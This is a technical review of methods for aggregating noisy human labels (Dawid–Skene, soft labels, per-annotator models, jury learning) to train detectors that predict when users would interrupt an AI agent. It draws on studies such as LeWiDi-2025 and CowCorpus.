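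Estimating error rates for a yes-or-no label requires at least three annotators unless there is outside information. Two people's votes supply only three independent proportions, which can't determine five unknowns (the base rate $\pi$ and two error rates per person). *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with two language-model classifiers and anchored the estimates with human labels.

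### MACE, GLAD and Raykar's method

Hovy and colleagues designed MACE in 2013 for paid online annotators, some of whom click through without reading. In the model, each annotator has a single competence score, the probability of giving the true answer on purpose, and otherwise picks labels by habit, regardless of the item.

GLAD also accounts for the difficulty of each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the probability that annotator $m$ labels item $i$ correctly as $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_m \beta_i})$, where $\alpha_m$ is the annotator's ability and a larger $\beta_i$ means an easier item. These symbols are not the sensitivity and specificity above. When $\beta_i$ is near zero, every annotator is right about half the time. That fits a blurred photograph better than a subtle danger in an agent's run, where annotators who miss the danger let the agent continue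 rather than flagging it half the time.

Raykar and colleagues bring in the content of the item. They train the classifier at the same time as they estimate the labels, and put its prediction $p_i$ for each item in place of the fixed share $\pi$. The result is a weighted vote:

$$\operatorname{logit}\mu_i = \operatorname{logit}p_i + c + \sum_j y_{ij}\left[\operatorname{logit}\alpha_j + \operatorname{logit}\beta_j\right],$$

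where $\operatorname{logit}$ is the logarithm of the odds and $c$ is the same for every item. A flag from an annotator with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 weighs about twice as much as one from the annotators in the table. The step itself counts too. If it resembles earlier failures closely enough for the classifier to give it 30% instead of 5%, a lone flag raises the probability to 48% instead of 10%. For agent runs this is probably the most useful of the three additions, because with only three votes per step there is a lot to gain from comparing steps.

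### When pooled labels beat separate ones

Even if every step has a true label, combining noisy votes into a single label may not be the best way to train on them. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2022) compares combining votes by majority or EM with keeping every vote and averaging the loss over them. With cross-entropy, averaging the loss is equivalent to training on the soft label, which is the share of votes each label received.

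Pooling produces cleaner labels, but keeping the votes separate gives the classifier more labels to learn from. Wei and colleagues derived upper bounds on the error of each approach. The bound is lower for separate labels when noise is high or annotators are few, and lower for pooled labels when there are many annotators. A larger dataset also favours pooling, because extra labels per example then help less.

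The experiments support this only in part. With artificial noise added to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, separate labels did better when annotators were few or very noisy. On a version with three human labels per image, about 18% of them wrong, separate labels reached 89.77% accuracy and majority labels 89.52%. Wei and colleagues present this as a win for separate labels, but the p-value was 0.708, so the gap could easily be due to chance. On another version, with under 10% of labels wrong, majority labels did significantly better in the statistical sense. Pooling also tended to do better on two yes-or-no tasks with artificial noise.

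A typical stop dataset has only a few annotators, and they miss a lot, which favours keeping their labels separate. Its labels are also yes-or-no, which may favour pooling. None of these experiments had positives as rare as stops, and all of them measured overall accuracy, which is misleading for detectors. The results are therefore weak evidence for or against pooling three people's votes on an agent run.

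### Errors that annotators share

Dawid–Skene assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies as the method's key assumption. Raykar and colleagues admit in a footnote that this is "not true in general", since nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer. Passonneau and Carpenter saw the assumption fail on hard cases too, in a project on labelling names in text where annotators tended to miss the same difficult names.

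Annotators of an agent run all read the same log, which often includes the agent's own explanation of what it is doing. A plausible but wrong explanation can mislead all of them. If nobody flags a step where the agent should have been stopped, the method in the example above gives that step a 0.4% chance of needing a stop, and reweighting the annotators won't correct the error.

Shared errors also make the method overconfident about flags. In the example, two flags out of three gave 76%. If the second annotator always reacts to the same things as the first, those two flags amount to one piece of evidence, and the correct figure is 21%.

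### Rare stops and lone dissenters

Majority voting can lose many rare labels even when its assumptions hold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps truly need a stop, and the same three annotators each have a sensitivity of 0.6. The majority label would miss 18 of the 50. In Modgil's run, a majority rule cut 23 flagged actions to six, though nobody knows how many of the 17 it removed truly needed a stop.

Defenders of a single label can reply that the discarded flags are mostly wrong. Of the 1,000 steps, about 143 get exactly one flag, and only 14 of those need a stop. If missing those 14 would do too much harm, the developer can keep the Dawid–Skene probabilities and label a step as a stop even when its probability is well below 50%, an adjustment that Raykar and colleagues describe. Zhao and colleagues' study offers some evidence that misses do more harm than false alarms. Two variants of the detector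 raised fewer false alarms but missed more necessary stops, and the agent completed 17 and 18 of the 50 tasks instead of 22.

More annotators would also help, provided the developer doesn't require a majority to flag a step before labelling it a stop. With nine annotators of the same quality, a step that four of them flag has a 94% chance of being a true stop. Labelling every step with at least four flags as a stop would catch 90% of the true stops and mislabel fewer than one in 1,000 harmless steps.

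Dawid–Skene can fail when only one annotator recognises a kind of danger. Suppose that, in another 1,000 steps, three annotators all flag the same 30 obvious failures. Annotator A, who knows about security, also flags 20 steps at which the agent exposes a password, and the other two miss them all. The method starts with a 33% probability that each of these 20 flags is correct. That probability falls to 8% after one round of re-estimation and 0.5% after two. The method ends up treating all 20 as false alarms and A as the only annotator with a specificity below 100%, even though A was the only one who made no mistakes.

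Something similar happens in simulations with MACE. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces a method that estimates separate true labels for different groups of annotators, and tests it on simulated majorities and minorities who systematically disagree. The method's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their real competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A developer relying on MACE could mistake good annotators who disagree for poor ones.

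One remedy is to give known experts more weight from the start. Raykar and colleagues do this with a prior on each annotator's sensitivity and specificity, which has the same effect as adding imaginary past steps to the annotator's record. If A starts the earlier three-annotator example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, A's lone flag gives a probability of 46% instead of 10%. But this requires knowing in advance who the experts are and what they are expert in. Raykar and colleagues note that some radiologists are good at finding particular kinds of lesion, but their model gives each radiologist a single sensitivity for all kinds. Similarly, a security specialist may be no better than anyone else at noticing that an agent has misunderstood its task.

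Another remedy is for annotators to talk before they vote. A can point to the exposed password, and the others will probably change their minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion in theory lets voters share sources, which gives each of them more to go on but makes their judgments more alike. Votes cast after a discussion are therefore no longer independent evidence, so a team that wants to use Dawid–Skene should also record votes before it. Discussion should help most when someone has overlooked a fact, and less when everyone sees the same facts but disagrees about how bad they are.

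### Whether there is a true label to find

All these methods depend on each step having a correct label. Low agreement alone doesn't establish Modgil's conclusion from the debugging run that intervention timing has "no single, stable ground truth". In the worked example, every step has a true label by construction, yet any two of the three annotators would have a kappa of only about 0.20. Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 labels per item for word meanings and obtained confident labels for many items, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly.

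Defenders can also accept that the correct label depends on a standard people made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems can work with such a standard, as long as people settled it before the vote. An operator's written policy could serve as that standard. Annotators would then judge whether a step breaks the policy, and a wrong answer would be an error. This works only to the extent that the policy settles the case, which a phrase like "searching aimlessly" does not.

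Modgil's figures give a more specific reason for caution. Annotator A agreed with both B and C more than chance predicts, but B and C agreed with each other less than chance predicts. If one true label lay behind all the votes and errors were independent, B and C should also have agreed more than chance predicts. No setting of the Dawid–Skene error rates can reproduce this pattern exactly. It could still be luck, since B and C would share no flags about one time in seven if they flagged at random. With only 56 actions, the run can't show whether there was a single standard to recover.

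## The case for learning the spread of votes

A developer can train on the votes without finding a single standard behind them. Modgil proposes collecting votes from many annotators and using the soft label as the target, because the timing of interventions is "inherently distributional". The detector would then predict what share of people would stop the agent at a given step.

A majority label leaves out how much the annotators disagreed. If two of three annotators flag a step, the label is "stop", just as if all three had flagged it. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) object to this practice in medical imaging. They write that a two-to-one vote among experts conveys "critically different information" from a unanimous one, and that merging the two creates "an illusion of certainty".

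Three annotators might all flag an agent's command that deletes the wrong database, but split two to one over its third attempt at a failing fix. An operator might want to block the first but just ask the user about the second. Majority labels give the detector the same target for both. They also give steps with one flag the same target as steps with none.

Lionetti and colleagues propose scoring models on the votes as well. An image that two of three experts call positive counts as two-thirds of a positive and one-third of a negative. On several of their nine imaging tasks, this changed which of four models ranked first. They tested only scoring, though, and note that evidence on training with uncertain labels is "yet to be collected" for these scores.

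### The soft-label loss

Let $s_{ik}$ be the share of annotators who chose label $k$ for step $i$, and $q_{ik}$ the detector's probability for that label. The soft-label loss is

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i \sum_k s_{ik} \log q_{ik}.$$

With two labels, this is the ordinary cross-entropy with a share in place of the 0 or 1. For a single step it splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k s_k \log q_k = H(s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s \,\|\, q).$$

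The first part, $H(s)$, is the entropy of the votes. It measures how divided the annotators are, and training can't reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the detector's probabilities equal the vote shares.

Suppose one annotator in three flagged a step. When the training target is the split of votes, a detector that gives "stop" a probability of 33% has a loss of 0.64, all of which comes from the entropy of the votes, and one that gives 5% has a loss of 1.03. When the target is the majority label, "continue", the 33% detector has a loss of 0.41 and the 5% detector has a loss of 0.05, so training pushes the probability of "stop" towards zero.

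### One vote at a time

A developer can aim at the same target without ever computing a share. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, draw one vote at random for each example at the start of every pass through the data, and train on it as an ordinary label. A step that one annotator in three flagged is then labelled "stop" in about a third of the passes. The expected loss over the draws is

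$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim s}\left[-\log q_y\right] = -\sum_k s_k \log q_k,$$

which is the soft-label loss.

The expected gradient is also the same. With respect to the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, the gradient for a drawn label $y$ is $q - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for the drawn label and a 0 for every other. The average of $e_y$ over many draws is $s$, so the average gradient is $q - s$. If a detector gives "stop" a 20% probability on the step with one flag in three, the gradient for the "stop" score is −0.8 when "stop" is drawn and +0.2 when "continue" is drawn. Weighted by one third and two thirds, these average −0.13, which is 0.20 − 0.33, so training raises the detector's probability towards a third.

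With two labels, single draws scatter around that average with variance $s(1-s)$, which is zero when annotators are unanimous and largest when they split evenly.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this on CIFAR-10H, which has labels from about 50 people for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained an image classifier from scratch on 80% of the photographs and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. Their main measure, soft negative log-likelihood, is the average soft-label loss on the test images.

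| Training target | Soft negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | KL divergence from the votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 0.356 | 86.9% |
| One drawn vote per pass | 0.505 | 0.352 | 87.0% |
| Majority label | 0.728 | 0.575 | 85.7% |

Soft labels and drawn votes performed almost identically, as expected from the mathematics. The classifier trained on majority labels was nearly as accurate, but its probabilities were much further from the votes.

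The team also simulated having fewer annotators by sampling 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image. Training on randomly drawn votes gave a lower loss than training on soft labels at every size (0.560 against 0.586 with five votes). So did two variants that cycled through the sampled votes in a fixed order. However, each of the 12 comparisons used only five runs, and none remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The reason for the advantage is also unclear. Random draws might keep a classifier from fitting an unreliable vote share too closely, but the fixed-order variants did just as well without random draws during training. A developer who has the raw votes can reasonably use either drawn votes or soft labels.

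Label smoothing, a common technique, softens labels without extra annotators by moving a fixed amount of probability from the chosen label to all labels equally. This makes a model less confident about everything, but it contains no information about which items divide people. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared smoothing with real votes on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs that 100 people each judged for whether one sentence follows from the other. Kohli measured how well each model's uncertainty tracked the annotators' disagreement from item to item. The correlation was 0.64 with soft labels based on the votes, 0.49 with majority labels, and between 0.45 and 0.49 with five strengths of smoothing.

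### What this means for live interventions

A detector can learn a spread of votes from live data, even though each step has only one label, provided that similar situations recur with different people. Suppose that 40 users reach steps that the detector can't tell apart, and ten of them intervene. The total ordinary loss on those 40 labels is 40 times the soft-label loss for a share of one quarter, and it is lowest when the detector outputs 25%. A developer who trains on such data is therefore already training towards a spread of votes.

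That condition holds for only part of the data Guo and colleagues collected. Similar pages and proposed actions should recur in the ten shared tasks, such as comparing the mileage of two used BMW X5s on a car dealer's website, at least until the runs diverge. Participants chose their other ten tasks themselves. One participant asked the agent to open an issue in a software repository to thank its developers. If nobody else tried anything similar, the detector has a single vote to learn from.

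In another experiment, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn vote for 5, 10 or 50 passes instead of drawing a new one for every pass. The loss rose from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 respectively. Training lasted 200 passes, so keeping votes for 50 passes gave each image only four draws, and roughly three-quarters of the advantage over majority labels disappeared. A live label never changes, so a large model that sees the same steps many times can memorise that a particular user stopped the agent at a particular step, without learning how often users stop at similar steps. Training for only a few passes and checking the loss on users left out of training should reduce this risk.

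### Why majority labels make a detector overconfident

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, offer a theory of why classifiers trained on majority labels lose their calibration to votes, meaning that their probabilities no longer match the share of annotators who choose a label. Such a classifier learns how often the majority chooses a label. Because a majority is more consistent than an individual annotator, that frequency is closer to 0 or 1 than the frequency for an individual.

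Take a kind of step that each annotator flags with a probability of 30%, independently of the others.

| Annotators per step | How often the majority flags the step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 15 | 5% |

If each step is labeled by the majority vote of 15 annotators, a detector that fits those labels well will output about 5% for steps that 30% of annotators would flag, and about 95% for steps that 70% would flag. Adding more annotators widens the gap between the detector's output and the share of annotators who would flag the step.

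In the theory, every example has a list of numerical features $x$, and an annotator votes "stop" with probability

$$P(\text{stop} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\langle \theta^\star, x\rangle}}.$$

The weights $\theta^\star$ are the same for all $m$ annotators, who vote independently given $x$. Logistic regression on all the individual votes recovers $\theta^\star$ as the data grow. On majority labels, it recovers weights that are in the right proportions but too large by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{m}$. The table fits this pattern, since the log-odds for 15 annotators are 3.5 times as far from zero as those for one, and $\sqrt{15}$ is about 3.9. Because the proportions are right, the detector can still rank the steps correctly, and its only error is overconfidence.

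Training on all the votes also uses the data more efficiently. The variance of the estimated proportions falls as $1/m$ with all the votes, but only as $1/\sqrt{m}$ with majority labels. A majority label is informative mainly when the annotators are close to evenly split, and few examples are that close when there are many annotators.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The simplest version requires normally distributed features, and all versions require annotators who share one linear rule. Cheng and colleagues find that the result partly reverses when annotators differ in how consistently they apply that rule and the fitted model doesn't account for the difference. As annotators are added, the estimate from separate votes eventually stops improving, while the estimate from majority labels keeps improving slowly. Cheng and colleagues see this as a practical reason to merge labels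 when a developer can't model the annotators' uncertainty well.

Even the looser version requires every annotator to be at fifty-fifty on the same steps. An annotator who is stricter than the rest doesn't meet that requirement, and annotator C in Modgil's run, who placed the most flags, may have been one. The theory therefore can't show which method is better for stop labels.

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, with 39 labels each. Using all the labels gave lower classification error and better calibration than using only the majority label. On the full CIFAR-10H set they saw little difference, because more than 80% of the images had unanimous labels. A gap appeared when they kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of people agreed. Agent runs also consist largely of steps that nobody flags, so a developer comparing the two methods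 should look separately at the steps where people disagree. A developer can also try to correct overconfidence after training, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) does.

### Whether the votes are the right target

Some researchers go further and hold that the spread of votes is the truth about a divided item. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is "the correct learning target, not a noisy estimate of it". They reason that a classifier already outputs a distribution, so collapsing the votes to a single label discards information the classifier could represent. They recommend collecting several labels per item by default for contested judgments, including those about safety.

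Singh and colleagues compared soft and majority labels on the ChaosNLI sentence pairs, on messages rated for politeness, and on some of the harder CIFAR-10H images. With soft labels, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and was statistically unchanged on the other two. KL divergence from the votes fell on all three. They put the average fall at 32%, but their reported divergences give falls of 13%, 16% and 32%, an average of about 20%. Model uncertainty also tracked human disagreement more closely, although on the sentence pairs the correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.28.

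Soft labels can look better than older labels simply because collecting new votes corrects old mistakes. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated this effect from the benefit of learning the spread of votes. They collected about six new annotations per image for two sets of digits, then trained models on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. For one neural network on ordinary handwritten digits, KL divergence on images that divided annotators fell from 1.66 with the new majority labels to 0.67 with the soft labels. On unanimous images, it was about 0.18 with either. The benefit therefore came from the spread of votes, mostly on divided images. They caution against extending the result from simple digits to language or specialised fields.

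All these experiments show that training on votes improves predictions of votes, but they can't show that a detector should predict votes, because KL divergence measures distance from the votes themselves. The argument by Singh and colleagues depends on the word "legitimately", since careless annotators also produce a spread. In the earlier Dawid–Skene example, where most lone flags were mistakes, a detector trained on soft labels would have learned the annotators' error rates along with the danger. The case for treating the spread as truth is therefore only as strong as the evidence that annotators would still disagree after a second, careful look.

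### How much three votes reveal

Even if the spread is the right target, three votes give a poor estimate of it. The true share is the fraction of a large population of similar annotators who would flag a step. If every true share is equally plausible before anyone votes, these are the plausible ranges for it after three votes.

| Flags out of three | Soft label | 95% range for the true share |
|---|---|---|
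| 0 | 0 | 0.6% to 60% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 7% to 81% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 19% to 93% |
| 3 | 1 | 40% to 99% |

When one of three annotators flags a step, the share of people who would interrupt it could be anywhere from almost none to four in five. The ranges for two and three flags also overlap heavily, which weakens the argument that those counts reflect different facts about a step. If 70% of annotators would flag a step, three picked at random will all flag it 34% of the time, and exactly two of them will flag it 44% of the time.

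A more realistic starting assumption narrows the range. A developer can build in a base rate like the 17% in Modgil's run by adding six imaginary votes (pseudo-counts) to every step, one of them a flag. A step with one real flag out of three then has an estimated share of 22%, with a range of 3% to 53%. Kohli tested a milder version of this method on ChaosNLI. With ten real votes per item, it brought the KL divergence close to the figure for 100 votes.

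Small samples harm training less than these ranges suggest, because errors in individual shares tend to cancel out across similar steps, as they do with drawn votes. Kohli measured the effect of sample size by training on samples of the 100 votes per item. The percentages below are shares of the improvement a model gained from training on all 100 votes instead of majority labels.

| Votes per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in tracking which items divide people |
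|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A smaller test on conversations that people had rated for safety showed a similar pattern, with three votes giving 90% and 62% of the two improvements. A detector trained on three votes per step could therefore match the shares fairly well overall but still be unreliable at picking out contested steps. An operator who wants to refer those steps to a person would need closer to 20 votes. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) similarly found that 15 or 20 labels per example approximated the full spread well.

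Rare stops make the problem harder because errors cancel out only across many similar steps. A kind of failure that appears twice in the training data contributes only six votes. Annotators supply more information when they give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) reports that far fewer annotators are then needed.

### What a share leaves out

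A detector could predict the votes perfectly and still not estimate the chance of harm. If only one of three annotators notices that the agent is about to publish a password and votes to stop it, the soft label is 0.33, but the harm is close to certain. If all three vote to stop a clumsy but harmless edit, the soft label is 1. If everyone overlooks a danger, the soft label is 0, so the detector is trained to miss it too.

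Zhao and colleagues instead had their labelling model, GPT-5.5, judge whether stepping in would make the agent more likely to finish its task than letting it continue, not whether the action could be more standard or efficient. Annotators who vote on whether they personally would stop the agent may well count untidiness as a reason to do so. Choosing a threshold for a detector trained on these votes also requires an estimate of damage, which the votes don't include.

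The share of votes also doesn't show who dissented. In Modgil's run, the 12 actions that only C flagged have a soft label of one third, the same as actions that only A or only B flagged, although C's flags may reflect one person's strictness. The soft label also depends on who was on the panel. Without C, those 12 actions would have had a soft label of 0, and a detector trained on those labels would interrupt less often.

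The same gap affects what the detector can do for each live user. Participants in the study by Guo and colleagues often left preferences out of their instructions, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent go against them. The share of other people who would interrupt at that point is weak evidence of whether this user would. An output of 25% could mean that every user interrupts at such steps a quarter of the time, or that a quarter of users always interrupt and the rest never do. The soft-label loss is lowest at 25% in both cases, but in the second case that output is wrong for every user.

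## The case for modelling each annotator

A detector that is given the user's identity can make different predictions for different users. Suppose a quarter of users always interrupt at a certain kind of step and the rest never do. Learning which users interrupt then cuts the average loss from 0.56, the lowest possible with one output for everyone, to almost nothing. But if every user interrupts at random a quarter of the time, the user's identity doesn't reduce the loss at all. Annotator-specific models are therefore worth building only if people differ from one another in stable ways.

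### Stable differences and the user's claim

Perspectivists think annotators often disagree systematically. Xu and Jurgens cite research finding that annotators' personality traits correlated with how leniently they rated, and that moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) cite a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with paid online annotators about hate speech.

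Merging annotators' votes can produce inconsistent labels even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose half of a large pool of annotators always flag an agent that installs software without asking, and the other half never do. A random panel of three will have a majority for stopping the agent half the time, so identical installations will get opposite labels in different runs. This variation is noise to a model trained only on the majority labels, but if the training data also records who cast each vote, the model can learn a simple rule for each annotator.

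With agents, there is also a moral argument. A toxic comment has many readers, but an agent usually works for one person, who gave the instruction and has to live with the result. That person has a good claim to decide when the agent should check in. In the earlier example of two agents about to delete old invoices, a perspectivist can reply that one user wants to be asked before every deletion and the other finds being asked a nuisance. Since each user owns the invoices in question, the detector should treat the two runs differently.

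### One output per annotator

Davani and colleagues use a shared encoder, a language model that turns each text $x_i$ into a list of numbers $h_i$. Each annotator $j$ then has a small output layer with its own weights:

$$p^{(j)}(y \mid x_i) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_j h_i + b_j).$$

The training loss sums the errors over whichever labels exist, so annotators don't all have to label the same items. Each label from annotator $j$ updates that annotator's weights and the shared encoder. All the labels therefore help train the encoder to represent the text, but the model learns how $j$ judges only from $j$'s labels.

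The team tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. For each post, the team compared the majority vote of the model's 18 outputs with the majority vote of the annotators who had labelled it.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
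| A separate model for each annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |
| Shared encoder, one output per annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

The separate models did worst because many annotators had labelled too little to train a whole model. The shared encoder had the best F1 and took barely longer to train than the majority-label model. But its advantage came from fewer false positives, and it detected only 60% of the hateful posts, compared with 69% for the majority-label model. A developer who worries most about missed stops would not consider the shared encoder an improvement, although changing the thresholds might alter the comparison.

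On a second dataset, in which 82 annotators had marked emotions in Reddit posts, the shared encoder scored higher than majority-label training on two emotions and lower on four. Some annotators had never marked a given emotion in the training data, so their outputs for that emotion had no positive examples to train on. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, the shared encoder scored higher on four of the six emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

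The spread of the outputs also tracked human disagreement better than the majority-label model's confidence did. But a developer may not need to model each annotator just to estimate disagreement. On the Gab posts, a single model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well.

### Annotator embeddings and juries

Thousands of users would need thousands of output layers, most of them with few labels to learn from. An alternative is to describe each annotator by a short list of numbers, an embedding, which the model takes as an input alongside the step. The smallest possible embedding is a single number for strictness:

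$$\operatorname{logit} p_{ij} = s(x_i) + b_j.$$

Here $s(x_i)$ is how serious step $i$ looks to an average person and $b_j$ is how far person $j$ departs from the average. If an average user has a 25% chance of stopping the agent at a step, a user with $b_j = 1.5$ has a 60% chance and one with $b_j = -1.5$ has a 7% chance. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which such an offset made predictions of individuals' toxicity ratings far more accurate.

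Unlike a single number, a longer embedding can describe a user who is strict about spending and relaxed about privacy, because the model learns how each of the embedding's numbers interacts with the content of the step.

Embeddings also make it easier to pool people partially, so that estimates for a person with few labels draw more on everyone else's labels. Suppose users stop the agent at 15% of steps on average, and the model gives that average the weight of 20 steps. A user who stops the agent at three of the first ten steps then gets an estimated rate of (3 + 3) / (10 + 20), or 20%. If they continue at the same rate and reach 60 stops in 200 steps, the estimate rises to 29%. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models in their survey pool partially.

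Jury learning combines embeddings of the content, the annotator and each group the annotator belongs to, such as age or political affiliation. Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 social media comments, with five toxicity ratings each on a scale from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators had each rated at least 20 comments. On unseen comments, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A version that used the annotators' groups but not their individual embeddings was off by 0.81, and a standard classifier that made the same prediction for everyone was off by 0.90. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, and modelling individual annotators accounted for the rest.

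The system uses a "jury" to reach a decision. A developer specifies the make-up of a jury of, say, 12 annotators. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median verdict, along with how often the juries disagreed. It can also search for the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

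Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries and got usable answers from 16. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original data, and 14% of the juries' classifications differed from a standard classifier's. This shows that the choice of jurors affects classifications, but not that the changed classifications were better.

An operator can also assign the seats differently for different kinds of steps. In the earlier example, the Dawid–Skene method came to treat a security specialist's lone flags as false alarms. An operator could instead give security specialists most of the seats whenever a step involves a password. The operator would need to know who the specialists are, but would no longer have to treat one person as the expert on every kind of step.

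### Past labels in a prompt, and clusters

A large language model can imitate an annotator without being trained on that person's labels. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted models with ten of an annotator's past labels to predict how that person would label a new item. The models reproduced individual habits. For example, one annotator who rated how closely pairs of questions matched in meaning used the score 0 far more than the others, and the models reproduced this only when imitating that annotator. They were worse at recognising contested items, and often predicted unanimity on examples that looked simple but had divided people.

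Labelling ten examples would be little work for a new user, but when stops are rare, ten randomly chosen steps contain few of them. If 15% of steps are stops, about one in five prompts built this way would contain none, and the model would have only examples of the user letting the agent continue.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups annotators who label similarly, a compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person. The method calculates Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators on the items both have labelled, uses 1 minus kappa as the distance between them, and sorts the annotators into a few clusters, usually three. Each cluster gets its own majority labels. In one dataset, a single annotator had supplied 46% of the labels and another only 4%, so clustering provided more data for learning the less active annotators' views.

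Belay and colleagues could apply clustering to 15 of their 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. An ensemble of cluster models beat an ensemble of individual models on 11 of the 15. But they scored both against the overall majority label, so the result doesn't show that the clusters preserved anyone's perspective. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) notes that most perspectivist papers still test against merged labels, which undercuts the purpose of collecting separate ones.

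Clustering annotators by kappa also requires pairs of people who have labelled the same items. Live users never judge the same step, so a developer with live data has to group them by something else, such as how often they intervene.

### LeWiDi-2025

The broadest comparison of these methods is a competition called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi). *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on its third edition, to which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams predicted the soft label for each item in one task and each named annotator's answer in the other.

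The four datasets differ a good deal in how much data they have on each annotator. The sarcasm data has 7,036 short exchanges and 872 annotators, who used a scale from 1 to 6. The irony data has 18,778 exchanges in nine languages, with yes-or-no labels from 506 annotators. The other two each have 500 items and the same four annotators throughout. In one, annotators rated how closely two questions match in meaning, from −5 to 5, and in the other they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

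The same three teams led both tasks. In each cell below, the first number is the error on individual annotators and the second is the distance from the soft label. Lower is better for both, but the distances use different scales, so they can be compared only within a column.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (1st) | 0.156 / 0.746 | 0.289 / 0.422 | 0.119 / 1.200 | 0.270 / 0.449 |
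| DeMeVa (2nd) | 0.172 / 0.792 | 0.300 / 0.469 | 0.134 / 1.120 | 0.228 / 0.382 |
| twinhter (3rd) | 0.228 / 0.835 | 0.319 / 0.447 | 0.080 / 0.983 | 0.124 / 0.233 |
| Most frequent answer | 0.239 / 1.170 | 0.316 / 0.518 | 0.362 / 3.231 | 0.345 / 0.595 |

Opt-ICL, DeMeVa (by Ignatev and colleagues) and twinhter all predicted each annotator's answers and then pooled those predictions into a soft label. Opt-ICL fine-tuned a language model and filled its prompt with as many of the annotator's earlier answers as would fit. The twinhter team trained a smaller model on pairs of a text and an annotator, and it did best where four people had labelled every item.

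Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding individual annotators improves predictions of the whole group. That is plausible, but the three leading systems also differed from the others in using the written explanations that came with the two small datasets. On the irony data, the team PromotionGo tied for first place on soft labels using a system that had no explicit information about annotators.

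The irony results are the most relevant to stop labels, because the labels are yes-or-no and come from many people with few labels each, about 186 on average. When predicting individual answers, always choosing the most frequent answer was wrong 31.6% of the time, and the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Soft-label predictions improved more, with the average error in the predicted share of "ironic" votes falling from about 26 percentage points to 21. This many labels per person was apparently enough to predict the share of votes somewhat better, but hardly enough to improve predictions of one person's answers.

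Opt-ICL found that using annotators' past answers improved performance a lot, while using their demographic details barely helped. Every annotator in the competition's test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well any system would handle a new annotator.

### CowCorpus

For agents, the main test of personal models is CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 web runs that Guo and colleagues collected from 20 users. It contains 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. Users stepped in to correct mistakes and to enforce preferences they hadn't mentioned. They also helped the agent with things like dropdown menus and captchas, which has little to do with anyone's standards.

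A clustering algorithm produced the four groups of users described earlier, which Guo and colleagues treat as distinct styles of working with an agent.

| Style | How often users intervened | When | Handed control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Often and heavily | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually |
| Hands-off | Never, in the recorded runs | – | – |

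The algorithm was set to find four groups, so it would have returned four from almost any 20 users. The styles describe these users reasonably well, but they aren't evidence that users in general fall into four types.

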